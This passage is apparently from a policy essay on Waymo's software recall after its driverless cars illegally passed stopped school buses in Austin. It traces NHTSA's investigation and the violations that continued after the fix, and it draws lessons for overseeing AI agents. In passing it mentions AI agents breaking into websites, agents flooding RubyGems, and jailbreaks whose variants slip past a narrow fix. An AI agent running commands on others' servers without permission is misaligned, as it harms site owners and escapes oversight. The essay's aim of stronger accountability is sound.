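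Austin's school district had better evidence, from cameras on its buses. It had installed them on all 519 buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Atlanta incident led the district to review its footage, and it found violations that its bus drivers had not reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025) reports that the district first contacted Waymo in late October, after a dozen violations, and asked for $2,100 in fines.

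By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The district sent Waymo a letter that day, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), demanding that it stop operating for about four hours each morning and afternoon, when the buses were running. Waymo didn't agree. The district could fine the company for each violation, but it had no quick way to get the cars off the road.

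### A recall by software update

Waymo had meanwhile traced a fault through its own monitoring, and explained the cause in a filing that NHTSA published, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The fault came from a routine software update, dated 20 August, that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The update reached most of the cars, which were already carrying passengers, in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and drove the car on to clear the path.

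On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus.

The recalled product was legally the software, in every driverless version from the 20 August release until the 5 November one, and no car had to go back to a garage. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected vehicles and knew which version each was running, so it had no customers to notify and no owner could put off the repair.

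Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December, 23 days after it had finished updating the cars. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, had emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix. She did not order it to do any of these things (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days after her email.

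The filing was late but still useful. In it, Waymo formally declared a safety defect and put the cause, the affected versions and the intended repair on the public record, so NHTSA could later compare the cars' behaviour with that record. Waymo had to file even though no car had hit anyone, because passing a stopped bus makes a collision more likely. Under the EU and Californian definitions of a reportable AI incident, a developer can usually wait until somebody suffers harm.

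### What the law provides at each step

| Step | What the law provides | What happened with the school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reporting | Companies must report crashes involving automated driving | There was no crash to report |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA can investigate on its own initiative | It opened one on 17 October 2025 |
| Information request | The company must answer or risk daily fines | NHTSA sent one on 3 December |
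| Declaring a defect | A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA | Waymo filed on 10 December |
| Remedy | The maker must repair the defect free of charge | Waymo had updated every car by 17 November |
| Public record | NHTSA publishes the maker's report | Anyone can read the cause and the affected versions |
| Recall query | NHTSA can examine whether the remedy worked | It opened one on 6 November 2026 |

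If a maker denies that its product has a defect, NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first establish the defect, and the maker can fight the order in court. Most recalls happen without such an order. The duty to repair for free mattered less here than it does for ordinary car owners, because Waymo was repairing its own cars.

A regulator can get much more information than an invited investigator, as NHTSA's request to Waymo shows. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation, and an explanation of the software's decision. It also asked for internal analyses, including drafts, and for every relevant design change since March 2020, along with any that Waymo might make in the next 120 days. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, because it would need that number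 to tell whether 19 violations came from a few hundred encounters or many thousands.

Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. If it didn't answer fully, it could have had to pay up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. OpenAI, by comparison, could simply have refused METR and Redwood's requests for data.

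NHTSA doesn't have to approve a fix before a company installs it, so the agency may not check the fix until it opens a recall query. Waymo validated its own update. By contrast, CAISI tested Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5, even though CAISI normally has much weaker powers than NHTSA.

### Violations after the update

Five of Austin's first 19 violations came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because some of the cars may not have received them yet. Later violations are much stronger evidence. CBT News reports another on 1 December. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars, but two or three more violations followed, according to Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport.

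The total had reached 24 by 14 January 2026. It had risen by five in the eight weeks after the district's November letter, compared with about 12 in the eight weeks before it. The fix may have helped, but schools were closed for part of the later period, so the real improvement was smaller than these figures imply. On 19 January, a camera filmed a Waymo car passing another bus while children waited to cross the street, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), a copy of a Verge article.

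One of the January cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them. By that account, the November fix targeted a different failure, in which the software decided by itself to clear the way for the bus.

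Waymo defined the defect narrowly, as cars moving off because their software classified them as blocking the bus, and linked only 12 citations to that behaviour. NHTSA's information request covered any Waymo car that passed a bus with its stop arm out, for whatever reason. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), so some had probably happened before the August release that Waymo blamed. A company can truthfully report that it has repaired a narrowly defined defect while its cars continue to pass buses, much as a developer can block one reported jailbreak but not its variations.

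In December, Waymo said its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers do often pass stopped buses. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But checking Waymo's claim requires knowing how often its cars meet stopped buses, and that figure isn't public. Even if the claim is right, it is about whether driverless cars are safer overall, and it doesn't explain why Waymo was getting new tickets for a fault it had declared repaired.

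### Reopening the case

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and intends to issue recommendations. NHTSA did not close its preliminary evaluation until 6 November, when it opened a recall query. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of the fleet Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Reuters, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026).

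A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March. The lack of citations would be good news, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

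If Waymo is right, the violations stopped about eight months before NHTSA reopened the case. The federal process has legal force, but it did not keep the cars away from Austin's school buses in the winter when the district most wanted help.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles moved faster over a different fault, ordering Waymo off the state's freeways on 17 November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June over the risk that they would drive into such zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). That time, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, started installing new software on 16 June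 and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's updated recall report (2026).

By the end of November, Waymo was recalling all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in two separate recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The freeway cases may have different causes, but the June repair evidently did not keep the cars out of every closed lane.

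### What carries over to general-purpose models

The public defect report is the part of vehicle law that would be most useful for AI models. The European Commission can have a model recalled, but no developer has to publish a comparable report on an ordinary repair. Such a report, required whenever an agent broke into somebody's website, would state which versions were affected, what caused the behaviour and what the new training was supposed to change. An official who later heard of another break-in could check whether the developer had already declared that fault repaired, and other developers could look for the same cause in their own models. The report should define the fault by what the agent did, as NHTSA did with the buses, and list the suspected cause separately.

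Interim limits would also carry over to AI agents. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads. It didn't yet have a permanent remedy, so it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. NHTSA (2026) required it to describe the permanent remedy in an amended report. A developer that can't yet train a dangerous behavior out of an agent could similarly remove the agent's internet access for tasks where the behavior appears, and still be required to fix it.

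Illegal passes of school buses are unusually easy to count. Texas law requires drivers to stop when a bus's stop arm is out, which is easy to verify, and a camera records the number plate. Experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on viruses was dangerous. An AI agent's break-in is closer to a traffic violation, since the agent either ran commands on someone else's server without permission or it didn't. But agents carry nothing like a number plate, so they are harder to identify, as the people who run RubyGems found when agents flooded their site.

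A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, much as Waymo can update its whole fleet. Most carmakers can't do this. But the developer doesn't control deployers' settings or downloaded copies of published weights. Updates can also cause new faults. An update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and retraining a model can change behaviour unrelated to the reported problem, so a regulator would need to test for new faults as well as the old one.

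NHTSA also has decades of experience with defects, which the new public bodies for AI lack. It still wasn't fast, and much of the evidence that the repair was inadequate came from cameras that a school district had installed to catch human drivers. An AI regulator couldn't count on such a record already existing and would have to create one, for instance by requiring developers to log agents' actions on outside websites and let inspectors search the logs after a repair.
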